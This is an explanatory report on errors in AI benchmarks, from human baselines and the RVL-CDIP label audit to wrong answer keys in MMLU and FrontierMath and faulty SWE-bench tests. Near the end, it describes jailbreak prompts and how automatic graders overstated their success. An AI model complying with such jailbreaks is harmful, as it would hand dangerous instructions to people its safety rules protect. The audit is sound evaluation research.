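Kang's team then measured how much such conditions matter. They took 960 questions from ten benchmarks, reduced each to two possible answers and tested 120 people. Online participants who saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question got 66.9% right. When they read the question first and could look at the image for as long as they liked, they got 81.0%. Of the 20 models in the study, 13 beat the first score and six beat the second.

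Published baselines can differ even more. For V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, the published human accuracy is 98.95%, but Kang's participants reached at most 60.6%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They could not zoom in, and the team used only 96 of the questions, so the lower score does not show that the published figure is wrong. A model that scored 80% on V\* would be far above one baseline and far below the other.

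Small groups add sampling error. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of language models' cognitive abilities, compares models with three groups of 12 people: high-school students, PhD students and IT engineers. If scores within a group have a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% confidence interval for the group's average extends about 6 points either way. A model that beats one student group's average by 4 points might not beat the average for all such students.

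Testing more people makes the average more precise, but only for the kind of people who took part. *MANBench* (2025) tested 575 people, recruited mainly through social media and personal contacts, on questions that combine text and images. With the same spread of scores, the average would be accurate to within a point for people like these but could still be well off for adults in general. The pay, $2 for a survey of about 20 minutes, may also have affected how hard participants tried.

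The right comparison group depends on the claim. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the results of experiments, recruited mostly people with doctorates and matched them to questions in their own fields. This group does not represent people in general, but it is the right one for deciding whether a model predicts experiments better than specialists do. For claims about general ability, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least completed upper secondary school. That sample would still exclude many of the world's adults, so a score above this baseline would not by itself show that a model outperforms adults in general.

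Readers can judge whether a group is suitable only if the developers describe it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the developers recruited them and what resources they could use. In the audit by Kang and colleagues, 28 of the 49 reports with a human baseline omitted even the number of participants.

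## 2015–2026: a document benchmark used for a decade before a full review

The RVL-CDIP benchmark tests whether a program can recognise the type of a scanned document, such as a letter, an invoice or a resume. Researchers have used it since 2015, but its builders never defined its 16 document types, so for years nobody had a standard for deciding whether a label was wrong.

### From court files to benchmark

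Lawsuits against American tobacco companies made millions of the companies' internal documents public, and about seven million went into a research collection called IIT-CDIP. Harley, Ufkes and Derpanis (2015), in *Evaluation of Deep Convolutional Nets for Document Image Classification and Retrieval*, drew 25,000 random pages from it for each of 16 categories, 400,000 in all, and set aside 40,000 as a test set. They used the documents' existing tags as labels.

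They knew these tags were imperfect, and their paper mentions "missing or erroneous tags" and overlapping categories. Many pages had several tags, but each page in the benchmark got only one label. Nobody recorded who had assigned the tags, though Larson and Leach think it was probably staff at the library that hosted the documents. The *RVL-CDIP* download page on Hugging Face lists the annotators only as "the same as in the IIT-CDIP collection" and leaves the entry for known limitations blank.

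RVL-CDIP became popular because no other benchmark of its kind was as large. Larson and Leach surveyed 34 papers that reported results on it. Twenty-three used only RVL-CDIP to test document classification, and another six added only data from the same tobacco archive. Early programs classified 88% to 91% of the test pages correctly. By 2024 the best reported accuracy was 98.8%, which made the task look nearly solved.

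### Faults reported one at a time

Stefan Larson, Kevin Leach and their colleagues published several partial audits before the full one. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Performance on Document Image Classifiers* (2022), Larson, Lim and colleagues found that models trained on RVL-CDIP did worse on documents from other sources. As far as they knew, nobody had tested this before.

The group then wrote the first criteria for the 16 categories and published them in *On Evaluation of Document Classification using RVL-CDIP* (2023). It estimated from a sample of 1,000 pages per category that 8.1% of the labels were wrong, and found many test pages that closely resembled training pages. By then the best reported accuracy was 97.7%. If the estimate was right, a model could reach that score only by reproducing at least about 72% of the wrong labels. The record of 98.8% came a year later, when readers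 could already have known that such a score was suspicious.

The student poster *Addressing Data Annotation Errors and Leakage in the RVL-CDIP Document Classification Corpus*, by Desai, Desai and colleagues, proposed a corrected version called RVL-CDIP++. The group published a paper in 2024 on the personal data in the scans and another in 2025 on identification codes that reveal a page's category. No study measured the faults together until the audit of October 2026.

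### Checking every label

To write their criteria, the auditors read 16,000 pages and described what each category contained, without trying to work out what the original labellers had intended. Where two categories contained the same kind of page, they usually followed the more common practice. Scanned cheques, for example, made up 8.8% of the "budget" pages they read and 3.8% of the "invoice" pages, so they assigned all cheques to "budget". Every cheque labelled "invoice" then counted as an error, although the labeller may have been following a sensible rule.

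Seven undergraduate volunteers then spent about two years checking all 400,000 pages. They answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether each page met the criteria for its recorded category. The project lead rechecked every "no" and "unsure", but only a sample of the "yes" answers. The auditors revised the criteria when they found new borderline cases.

The auditors found that 10.5% of the labels were wrong. About half of the mislabeled pages (5.2% of the whole set) fitted none of the 16 categories. Another 3.8% of the set belonged in a different category, and 1.5% fitted two or more categories equally well. The error rate ranged from 1.5% for resumes to 31.3% for letters. Of the 3,878 "letters" that the auditors moved to another category, 84% were memos.

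The full review found more errors than the 2023 estimate, even without counting pages that fit several categories, which the earlier figure also excluded. The 2023 paper describes its sample as test pages, while the 2026 audit describes that sample as training pages, but the full review found a higher error rate, about 9%, in both sets. Larson and Leach suggest that some patterns are visible only to someone who reads a whole category. Part of the difference may also come from the group's growing familiarity with the data.

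The reviewers agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.74 on a sample of 1,500 pages. But that sample covered only five categories and left out budgets, invoices, forms and questionnaires, all of which had error rates above 14%. The reviewers also saw the recorded label before judging the page, so they may sometimes have deferred to it. Since the lead rechecked few of the "yes" answers, the review probably missed more errors than it wrongly reported.

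The bigger uncertainty is that the auditors wrote the criteria themselves. Other people might separate letters from memos, or budgets from invoices, differently. The auditors moved 6,690 pages between the categories in these two pairs. If all the original labels on those pages counted as correct, the error rate would fall from 10.5% to about 8.8%. Broader definitions could also cover some of the pages that now fit no category. But only very generous criteria would bring the error rate down to 1.2%, the share of answers that the best model supposedly got wrong.

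### What a score of 98.8% implies

In the formula for measured accuracy, a(1 − e) + re, the accuracy a on correctly labelled pages cannot exceed 1. If 10.5% of the labels are wrong, a system that scores 98.8% must therefore reproduce a share r of them, where

r ≥ (0.988 − 0.895)/0.105 ≈ 0.89.

This assumes that the test set has the same error rate as the whole collection. The auditors counted 4,317 wrong labels in the test set's 40,000 pages, a slightly higher rate that gives the same result. A system that scores 98.8% matches 39,520 recorded labels. At most 35,683 of those are correct, so the system must match at least 3,837 of the wrong labels, or 89% of them.

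On 640 of the 4,317 pages, the recorded label is one of several that fit, so a system that repeats it has not really made a mistake. Not counting these pages as mislabelled lowers the minimum only to 87%. Either way, a system with perfect judgement that never reproduced a wrong label would score about 90% and appear far worse than the record holder.

The model that holds the record, LayoutLLM, can't be checked directly to see which labels it reproduces, because its developer has not released the trained model. The same is true of the next two models in the ranking. Only five of the 34 papers in the survey came with a trained classifier from their own authors. Larson and Leach suggest that developers who can't release a model should at least publish its answer for each test page, so that others could rescore it with corrected labels.

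### Why confident learning missed most of the errors

Two years of reading is impractical for most benchmarks, so Larson and Leach tested whether confident learning, which looks for labels that conflict with a model's predictions, could have replaced it. They ran it on the test set with eleven models trained on the original labels. Their review had found that 11.8% of the test labels were wrong or doubtful. Confident learning estimated 2.0% to 6.0%, depending on the model, and flagged only 10.5% to 22.8% of the labels the review had identified.

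Confident learning failed because the models had learned the same mistakes. Thousands of memos in the training data are labelled "letter", so a model trained on them learns to classify such memos as letters. When a memo in the test set has the same wrong label, the model confidently predicts that label, and there is no disagreement to flag. Among the test pages labelled "letter", 30.7% had a wrong or doubtful label, and confident learning found only about one in eight of these. It found the fewest errors overall with LayoutLMv3, the most accurate of the eleven models by the original labels.

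The flags were still useful for finding some errors. Between 40% and 57% of the flagged pages had wrong or doubtful labels, compared with about 12% of random pages. An auditor with little time would do well to start with the flagged pages, but could not use the number of flags to estimate how many errors the benchmark contains.

### Near-duplicates and stamped codes

A model could also gain points from overlap between the training and test sets. The auditors found that 35.2% of the test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. They counted two scans of the same page, and also two copies of the same form with different entries, because a document's type depends mostly on its layout. The share ranged from 2% of file folders to 82% of specifications. When checked against pairs the auditors had judged by hand, their search made no false matches but missed about one true pair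 in six, so the real share is probably higher.

The validation set, a separate 40,000 pages that developers use to tune their models, had almost the same share of near-duplicates, 35.4%. This suggests the duplicates were already spread through the collection before anyone divided it into training and test pages, so shuffling and dividing the pages again would not help.

About 92% of the pages also have an identification code, which the parties to the lawsuits stamped on them to keep track of the evidence. Larson and Leach trained a classifier on these codes alone, using features such as their position, format and digits. It classified 69% of the test pages correctly, compared with about 6% for guessing. In a sample of 11,200 pages, 99.9% of the codes on handwritten pages began with the digit 5. Perhaps people had kept similar documents in the same files and numbered them together, but no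 record of the numbering exists to confirm this.

### Models that never saw the benchmark

Evidence that a shortcut exists does not show how much models use it. If a model's accuracy falls when the auditors erase the codes, the model may have relied on them, or erasing them may have made the pages harder to recognise. Pages without a near-duplicate could also be more unusual and therefore harder for any model.

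To separate these explanations, Larson and Leach also tested models that had not been trained on RVL-CDIP. These models were given each page, or its text, and chose one of the 16 category names. They could not have learned the benchmark's codes, duplicates or labelling mistakes. If a change to the test pages hurts only the trained models, the change probably removed something they had learned from the benchmark.

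Erasing the codes lowered accuracy by 3.1 to 4.8 points for the seven image models that the auditors had trained, and by 11 points for Donut, a document model that its own developers had trained on the benchmark. Four image models and a text model, Jev, none of them trained on the benchmark, gained 0.3 to 1.8 points. When Jev received images instead of text, erasing the codes lowered its accuracy by 0.6 points, but only because it made file folders harder to classify, since the code is often one of the few marks on the page.

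The evidence on duplicates is less clear. On test pages without a near-duplicate, the trained models were 1.8 to 4.2 points less accurate, while the accuracy of the untrained image models and Jev changed by −0.6 to +1.4 points. But the accuracy of four large language models that classified the pages' text changed by −2.6 to +0.3 points. The remaining pages may therefore be somewhat harder to classify from text alone, and memorization of the training pages may explain less of the drop.

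The auditors had also collected 1,002 pages from other sources in 12 of the categories, most of them created on a computer and more recent than the tobacco files. Image-only models trained on RVL-CDIP lost 16 to 28 points on these pages. The untrained image models did far better on them than on the tobacco documents, which shows that the new pages were not inherently harder.

| Image model | Accuracy on the RVL-CDIP test set | Accuracy on documents from other sources |
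|---|---|---|
| DiT, trained on RVL-CDIP | 92.8% | 71.2% |
| SigLIP 2, never trained on it | 54.0% | 93.1% |

A company choosing between these two models by their benchmark scores would have picked the one that performed worse on modern documents. The auditors accepted only clear examples of each category when they chose the new pages, which probably contributed to the size of the reversal, but both models classified the same pages.

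### Correcting the faults together

Larson and Leach retrained 13 models on pages with corrected labels and no codes, then tested them on pages that also had no known near-duplicate in the training data. They left out test pages that fitted no category or more than one, and pages they were unsure about. The models scored 0.9 to 2.9 points higher than under the original conditions, and the best, LayoutLMv3, rose from 94.8% to 96.5%.

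The scores changed little because correcting the labels raised them and removing the codes and duplicates lowered them. However, the separate effects do not add up to the total change, as the changes in accuracy for three of the models show (in percentage points).

| Model | Labels corrected | Codes removed | Duplicates removed | Sum of the three | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | +3.5 | −0.7 | −3.2 | −0.4 | +1.3 |
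| RoBERTa | +3.5 | −0.9 | −2.8 | −0.2 | +1.6 |
| LayoutLMv3 | +2.7 | −0.3 | −1.8 | +0.5 | +1.7 |

For ResNet-50 and RoBERTa, the sum even has the wrong sign. The main reason is that near-duplicates and label errors tend to occur on different pages. Among test pages without a near-duplicate, 13.1% had a wrong or doubtful label, compared with 9.4% of pages with one. Removing the duplicates therefore raises the share of bad labels in the test set. This lowers scores further, but correcting the labels removes that part of the loss.

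Erasing the codes lowered the image models' accuracy by 11.6 to 18.3 points on the pages that the auditors left out as unclassifiable or doubtful, compared with 2.2 to 3.6 points on the rest. If a page has no recognisable document type, a model cannot work out its label from the content, but the code can show where the page was filed, and so which label its neighbours had. This helps explain how a model can match so many labels that make no sense.

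Training on corrected labels also improved the models, which the original test could not show. LayoutLMv3's accuracy on the documents from other sources rose from 83.7% to 97.2% when it was trained on corrected labels with the codes still in place. Nearly all of this gain came from handwritten pages. Models recognised 16% to 31% of these pages when trained on the original labels and 93% when trained on the corrected ones.

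Scores of models that read text are also hard to compare, because RVL-CDIP contains only images and developers must choose their own software to extract the text. Using Amazon's Textract instead of the free program Tesseract raised accuracy by 4.1 to 8.3 points. Successive versions of LayoutLM differ by only 0.19 to 0.82 points in published results, so a reader cannot tell whether a small lead comes from a better model or better text. Larson and Leach used Textract throughout their joint test and released the text from both programs so that others can use the same input.

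### How the data's origin explains its faults

Larson and Leach trace most of these problems to where the pages came from. Lawyers and librarians used the tags to find documents rather than to define categories for a machine to learn, so rough tags were good enough. Repeated scanning left duplicate pages in the archive, and legal procedure required the codes. The lawsuits also limited the collection to one industry and to documents from before 2006.

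The benchmark also contained private information, because nobody removed it from the tobacco companies' personnel files before the documents became public. The auditors found sensitive personal data on 15,956 pages, including 2,342 US Social Security numbers, and replaced it with invented details in the version they released.

They recommend that auditors first ask how a dataset came about, since other administrative records or pages collected from the web will have their own characteristic faults. The advice is sensible, but RVL-CDIP is a single case, and the auditors connected its faults to its origin after finding them. A stronger test would be to predict another dataset's faults from its origin and then look for them, as Manrai and colleagues did when they predicted which patients had received false genetic reports.

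### Repairing the benchmark or retiring it

Larson and Leach want researchers to keep using RVL-CDIP. It is the largest shared benchmark for document classification, and without it researchers would have no common basis for comparing models. They recommend using the corrected version, also reporting results on documents from other sources, and starting work on a replacement. A replacement could be much smaller, because modern models need far fewer labelled examples than the 320,000 training pages in RVL-CDIP. Its builders should publish their category definitions, allow several labels per page and check for duplicates before release, when these steps take much less work than a two-year review.

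The case for repair is reasonable if researchers switch to the corrected version. They may not, since people kept using the faulty code table for the German credit data after a correction was available. Old RVL-CDIP scores will also remain in the literature, and most of the models behind them are unavailable for retesting. Those scores would not be comparable with a new model's score on the corrected pages, because the two come from different tests.

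## 2020–2026: wrong answers and faulty tests in evaluations of language models and coding agents

The review of RVL-CDIP took two years because volunteers had to look at every page. By the mid-2020s, language models answered many exam questions well enough that auditors of newer benchmarks could start with the items where a model gave a different answer from the recorded one and explained why. This made errors much quicker to find. But models share mistakes, so this method doesn't flag a wrong recorded answer that all the models reproduce.

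### MMLU, reviewed by experts and by models

Developers had used the exam benchmark MMLU for four years when *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) reported a review called MMLU-Redux. Fourteen experts began with 3,000 questions. In virology, 57% of the questions they examined were faulty, and the recorded answer to one was to send the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola. The experts found errors in more than 9% of all the questions they reviewed and estimated a rate of 6.49% for the whole benchmark, or about 900 questions. These errors include unclear questions and copying mistakes as well as wrong recorded answers.

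Models sometimes gave the recorded answer to a faulty question, which the paper treats as possible evidence that they had memorised the benchmark. This evidence is weaker when a question has two defensible answers, because a model can choose the recorded one without having seen it before.

In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder published a preprint that used models to look for wrong answer keys. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same option and the key listed a different one. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these disputes, and the key was wrong in all 63. The models were right in 61. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct option, and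 on the other, experts preferred an option that was neither the models' choice nor the one in the key.

One question was how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system would affect US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP). According to the answer key, both would fall. All 12 models answered that net exports would fall and GDP would stay the same. They were right, because the purchase adds to domestic spending exactly what the import subtracts from net exports.

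A dispute by all 12 models was therefore a reliable sign of a wrong answer key, but most wrong keys did not draw one. MMLU-Redux had already corrected 85 keys among the 5,406 questions. All 12 models disputed the original key in only 34 of those cases, so an auditor who relied on unanimity would have missed the other 51 (60%).

The experts missed errors too. Yue and Vance found 29 wrong keys that MMLU-Redux had not accounted for. If the experts had examined all 5,406 questions, they caught only 34 of the 63 errors that the models exposed, or 54%. If they caught the same share of all wrong keys, their 85 corrections imply a total of

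85 × 63/34 ≈ 158.

The two reviews together found 114 wrong keys, so an estimated total of 158 would leave about 44 that neither caught. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. It assumes the two searches are independent, but here they probably aren't, because obvious errors are easy for both experts and models to find. If the searches aren't independent for this reason, the true total is higher than 158.

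### What agreement between models is worth

When all the models give the same answer and it differs from the key, the key is more likely to be wrong if the models rarely make the same mistake. Suppose a test has 5,000 questions, 100 of them with wrong keys, and the models all give the right answer to 40 of those 100. If they also all make the same mistake on 0.1% of the 4,900 questions with correct keys, that adds about five disputes, and the key is wrong in 40 of 45 (89%). At 5%, it adds 245 disputes, and the key is wrong in 40 of 285 (14%).

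MMLU's questions are easy for current models. On at most six of the more than 5,000 questions in Yue and Vance's study, the number of disputes left unresolved, did all 12 models agree on an answer that contradicted a correct key. Shared mistakes are common on harder tests. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight candidate answers to each question in several medical tests. In three of them, all eight answers agreed on 55% to 59% of the questions, and the shared answer was wrong according to the key in 13% to 22% of those cases. On the much harder MedXpertQA, all eight agreed on 29% of the questions, and the shared answer was wrong 79% of the time. Some of those keys may also be faulty, but an auditor who rejected all of them would discard almost a quarter of the test.

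When models miss a question, their agreement on one answer is stronger evidence of a faulty key than the misses alone. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined more than 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro, most of which have ten options. All 37 models missed the same 160 questions, and the key was correct for most of these. But on seven questions, 36 or 37 models chose the same option that the key marked wrong, and six of the seven had a wrong key or more than one correct option. If the models had picked at random among nine wrong options, the most popular option would have been chosen by only about eight models.

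*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a smaller study, had similar results. It tested models on statistics exams and checked the original exam papers for every multiple-choice question that at most one model got right. The check found two wrong answers in the key to a high-school exam. The other questions were hard, or depended on an image or another question that the models could not see.

Agreement among four models may be weak evidence that an answer is right if they have all learned the same habit. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six science problems on which four models gave the same answer and the grader marked it wrong. In two, the answer was right but the grader rejected its format, for example by not accepting "1, 2, and 4" where the recorded answer was "1, 2, 4". The paper classes the other four as real shared mistakes. In one of these, all four models gave an energy of 1900 kilojoules per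 mole, while the recorded answer was the same quantity converted to 11.44 kilojoules per gram. If the question did not ask for energy per gram, this case looks more like a fault in the question than a mistake by the models.

Counting how many models agree on an answer therefore overstates the evidence for it. If 12 models each made independent mistakes on 10% of the questions, all 12 would practically never choose the same wrong option. Real models do, because they have learned from similar material and make related errors. Their answers still differ considerably. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that any two models with more than 60% accuracy on MMLU-Pro gave different answers to 16% to 38% of its questions. Agreement between models from different companies carries some information, but much less than agreement among a dozen independent experts would.

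When an audit uses only a few models, they often all choose the same answer. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* used three models to search for errors in MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images. On 134 questions (8.9%), all the usable answers agreed with each other and differed from the key, but on 17 of these only two models gave a usable answer. The paper treats the 134 as candidates for review. An independent human review had estimated a similar error rate for MMStar, but the 134 questions are not necessarily the ones with errors.

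### Asking a model to review the key

An auditor can also ask a model to judge the recorded answers directly. In the medical study *From Small to Large*, all 12 models missed 107 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed those questions, along with 445 on which four leading models disagreed and 60 that all 12 had solved. The researchers shuffled the three groups together and hid the other models' answers. Claude had to choose its own answer to each question before rating the recorded one. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the recorded answer, then re-examined every objection.

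| Questions | Reviewed | Objections upheld | Key wrong | Key outdated | Another answer equally defensible | Question ambiguous or flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 models missed them | 107 | 65 | 18 | 1 | 22 | 24 |
| Leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 | 4 | 2 | 15 | 39 |
| All 12 models solved them | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reviewers judged the key plainly wrong in only 22 of the 125 upheld objections. In 63, the question was ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and in 37, another answer was equally defensible. Agreement among the models was also much weaker evidence of a problem than in MMLU. At least eight models had agreed on an answer other than the key for 94 of the missed questions. The objection was upheld for 59 of these (63%), and the second reviewer chose the models' answer for only 45 (48%).

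The lack of objections in the last row is encouraging, but 60 questions are too few to rule out a fault rate of up to about 5%. More importantly, hiding the other models' answers from the reviewing model prevents copying, but one that shares their misconceptions will still accept the same wrong keys.

*Unanimously Wrong* tried to get models to abandon shared mistakes by giving them evidence against their own answer and asking again. The majority changed its answer in 14% to 26.5% of cases when that answer was wrong according to the answer key, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% when it was right. This difference can help an auditor decide which disputes to examine first, but it can't settle them, because most of the wrong majorities kept their answer.

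### FrontierMath: from one error in twenty to two in five

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems that specialists may need hours or days to solve. The research organisation Epoch AI developed it with funding from OpenAI. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate problems, and Tier 4 contains research-level problems. Besiroglu, Glazer and Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that the best models solved less than 2% of the problems at launch. Mathematicians had reviewed every problem, but second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about one in 20.

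Even the public examples got little scrutiny. The post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that the first one contained a formula that made no sense, and that apparently nobody had reported it. The problem's author confirmed the mistake.

In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that 7% of the problems in the original release had errors, and it knew of uncorrected errors in 2%. Of the 290 problems, 165 (57%) had been solved by some model in at least one attempt, and Epoch AI estimated that the share would stay below 70% even with unlimited further attempts. Allowing 10% for errors left about 20% of the problems that were probably too hard for the models of the time.

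Stronger models then began to expose faults by solving the problems. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Epoch AI, while testing GPT-5.2 Pro, found issues with two Tier 4 problems for which the model should have received credit. The automatic grader was at fault in one and the wording in the other, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Together, two problems are worth about 4 percentage points on the 48-problem test. The changelog also describes a public problem whose wording was wrong. Several models had been solving it correctly as written, but their answers did not match the recorded one.

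On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the flagged errors, and one month later Epoch AI released version 2. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that this version addressed errors in 42% of the original problems.

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors | Problems in version 2 |
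|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% | 43 |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% | 338 |

Differences in definition alone cannot explain a rise from 5% to 42%, although the early estimates probably used a narrower idea of an error and some corrections in version 2 may not have changed an answer. Checking such a problem properly means solving it, which can take a specialist days. A reviewer who only reads the author's solution is likely to follow the same reasoning and miss the same gap. A model that can solve the problem on its own produces a second solution at little expense, and a conflict between the two gives the reviewer a specific step to check.

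The corrections also undermine the 2025 estimate of what was out of models' reach. About 57% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 had no error, and models had solved 57% at least once. The match is partly coincidence, because some faulty problems still had an obtainable answer. But if 43% were faulty, that share and the 70% within reach add up to more than 100%. Many of the unsolved problems may have been impossible to answer as recorded, and nobody could tell from the old scores how many were only hard.

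Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4 of version 1, both records at the time. On version 2, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on Tier 4, or 40 of the 41 private problems, and calls the tier saturated. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* lists a later score of 100% for GPT-6.1 Sol, from a test Epoch AI ran in September 2026. These scores come from different models, so the rise does not measure the effect of the corrections. A solver that never reproduced a wrong answer might have scored no higher than about 62% on the old Tier 4, so version 1 could not have shown that models could solve nearly all of the problems.

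Epoch AI has since moved to a test without an answer key. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes 68 mathematical problems that were open in August 2026. Models must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This avoids wrong reference answers, but the Lean statement of a problem could still be incorrect.

### Hard questions that nobody re-solved

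Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, had a similar weakness. Reviewers did not have to verify a contributor's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. The benchmark's builders also screened for questions that AI models got wrong, which tends to increase the share of questions with incorrect reference answers. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions with an AI agent that searches the scientific literature, and had human experts check a sample. It estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers.

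The builders later arranged another expert review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, and estimated the rate of disagreement at about 18%. An answer can be correct even if a paper conflicts with it or one expert disagrees, so both figures depend on the criterion used. Neither figure should be applied to the whole exam, which includes many mathematics questions.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports a review of 56 of the 70 research-style challenges in the CritPt benchmark. The official solutions are not public, so specialist physicists solved the challenges themselves. They found faults in 21 of the 56 (38%), repaired 19 and excluded two. They reviewed challenges regardless of how a model had answered them, so this rate is not inflated, as many others are, by starting from a model's wrong answers.

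The reviewers also identified five errors by GPT-5.6-Sol Max. If it made no others on the 54 remaining challenges, it would score about 91%, compared with 32% on all 70 before the audit. The faulty challenges could explain only part of the difference. The original score also averages five attempts and includes 14 challenges that the specialists did not review, and the automatic grader may have rejected correct answers.

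### How hidden tests grade a software fix

Coding benchmarks usually grade answers by running tests instead of comparing them with an answer key. Each problem in SWE-bench, released in 2023, pairs a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects with the change a programmer made to fix the bug. A model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and must write its own change. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, while the second passes on the old code and should still pass after the change. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

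These tests are the reference data, and they can be wrong in ways that a letter in an answer key cannot, because programmers write them to check one particular fix when there are often many correct ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a problem from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem description. A model that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails before the tests examine its work.

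Tests can also check for work that is missing from the task description. One change to SymPy, a mathematics program, fixed three separate faults, but the benchmark's task description mentions only one of them. Models often repaired that fault correctly and failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI had already tried to remove such problems. In 2024 it had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three engineers assigned to each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026, the best score on these 500 had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark.

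OpenAI selected 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found material faults in 82 of them, or 59.4%. In 49 problems the tests required details that the problem description did not state, in 26 they checked for functionality it did not ask for, and seven had other faults. The failed attempts probably made these faults easier to see, because reviewers could look at actual solutions the tests had rejected instead of having to imagine correct ones that they would reject.

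The 59.4% rate does not apply to all 500 problems, because OpenAI selected the 138 based on o3's failures, and faulty tests are one of the main causes of failure. If none of the other 362 problems had a fault, the overall rate would be 16.4% (82 of 500). If 5% of them did, it would be about 20%. The true rate is unknown. Problems that o3 solved reliably are less likely to have tests that reject correct work, but they could still have tests that accept incomplete work, which an audit of failures would miss.

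### When models know what the hidden tests require

If no model could pass the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score on SWE-bench Verified would be 83.6%, only a little above the best score at the time. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth up to 6.2 percentage points. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only", though its description did not. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django, the web software in question, had added the parameter around version 4.1.

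The projects are public, so models can learn the fixes during training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the problems. All three could reproduce the programmer's original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. A model with such knowledge can pass a faulty test that a better programmer without it would fail. Passing this way is equivalent to reproducing a wrong label, so the worst problems in the benchmark measure memory.

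OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and described the result in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and failed attempts and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents that could run the code investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed every flagged task and formed their own judgement before they saw the filter's analysis.

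The researcher and agents judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken (27.4%), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The 445 tasks that the filter did not flag never got the same review, so all three figures leave out any broken tasks among them.

If 30% of tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 70%. A model that scores 80.3% must pass at least a third of the broken tasks, since (80.3 − 70)/30 ≈ 0.34. Tests that accept incomplete fixes explain some of these passes. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Such tests raise scores, while tests that reject correct solutions lower them, so the total number of broken tasks is not enough to tell whether a model's score is too high or too low.

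OpenAI has an interest in the outcome because it sells models that compete on these benchmarks. But its audit of SWE-bench Verified found faults in a benchmark it had helped to build, and the withdrawal reversed its own advice. OpenAI traces many of the faults to the source of the tasks, which came from reports and tests that programmers had written to work with one another, often after long discussions, rather than to define a self-contained exam. The archive tags in RVL-CDIP had caused similar problems.

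### Safety tests that counted the wrong thing

A safety benchmark's labels can be accurate and still measure something other than the behaviour it is named for. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules, for instance by disguising a request for dangerous instructions. Souly, Lu and colleagues audited tests of such prompts in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) and found that many of the automatic graders in use gave a jailbreak credit when the model did not refuse, even if its answer was vague or useless.

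Suppose a jailbreak stops a model from refusing 60 of 100 dangerous requests, but only 15 of the answers contain instructions that would work. A grader that looks for refusals would report a success rate of 60% instead of 15%. Souly and colleagues compared automatic grades with human judgements and found that existing graders substantially overstated how well jailbreaks worked. One reason they found is that prompts that get past a model's refusals tend to make its answers less competent.

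The auditors found the fault by asking what a harmful answer would have to contain and checking the grades against that. More careful labelling under the old rule would not have helped, because every annotator could agree that the model had not refused. Agreement between models would not have revealed the fault either.

### Why removing disputed questions seldom changes a ranking

In several audits, removing the flagged questions hardly changed the order of the models. In *From Small to Large*, dropping all 125 faulty questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points. The only change in the ranking of the 12 models was that two DeepSeek models, which had tied at 86.83%, ended up 0.31 points apart.

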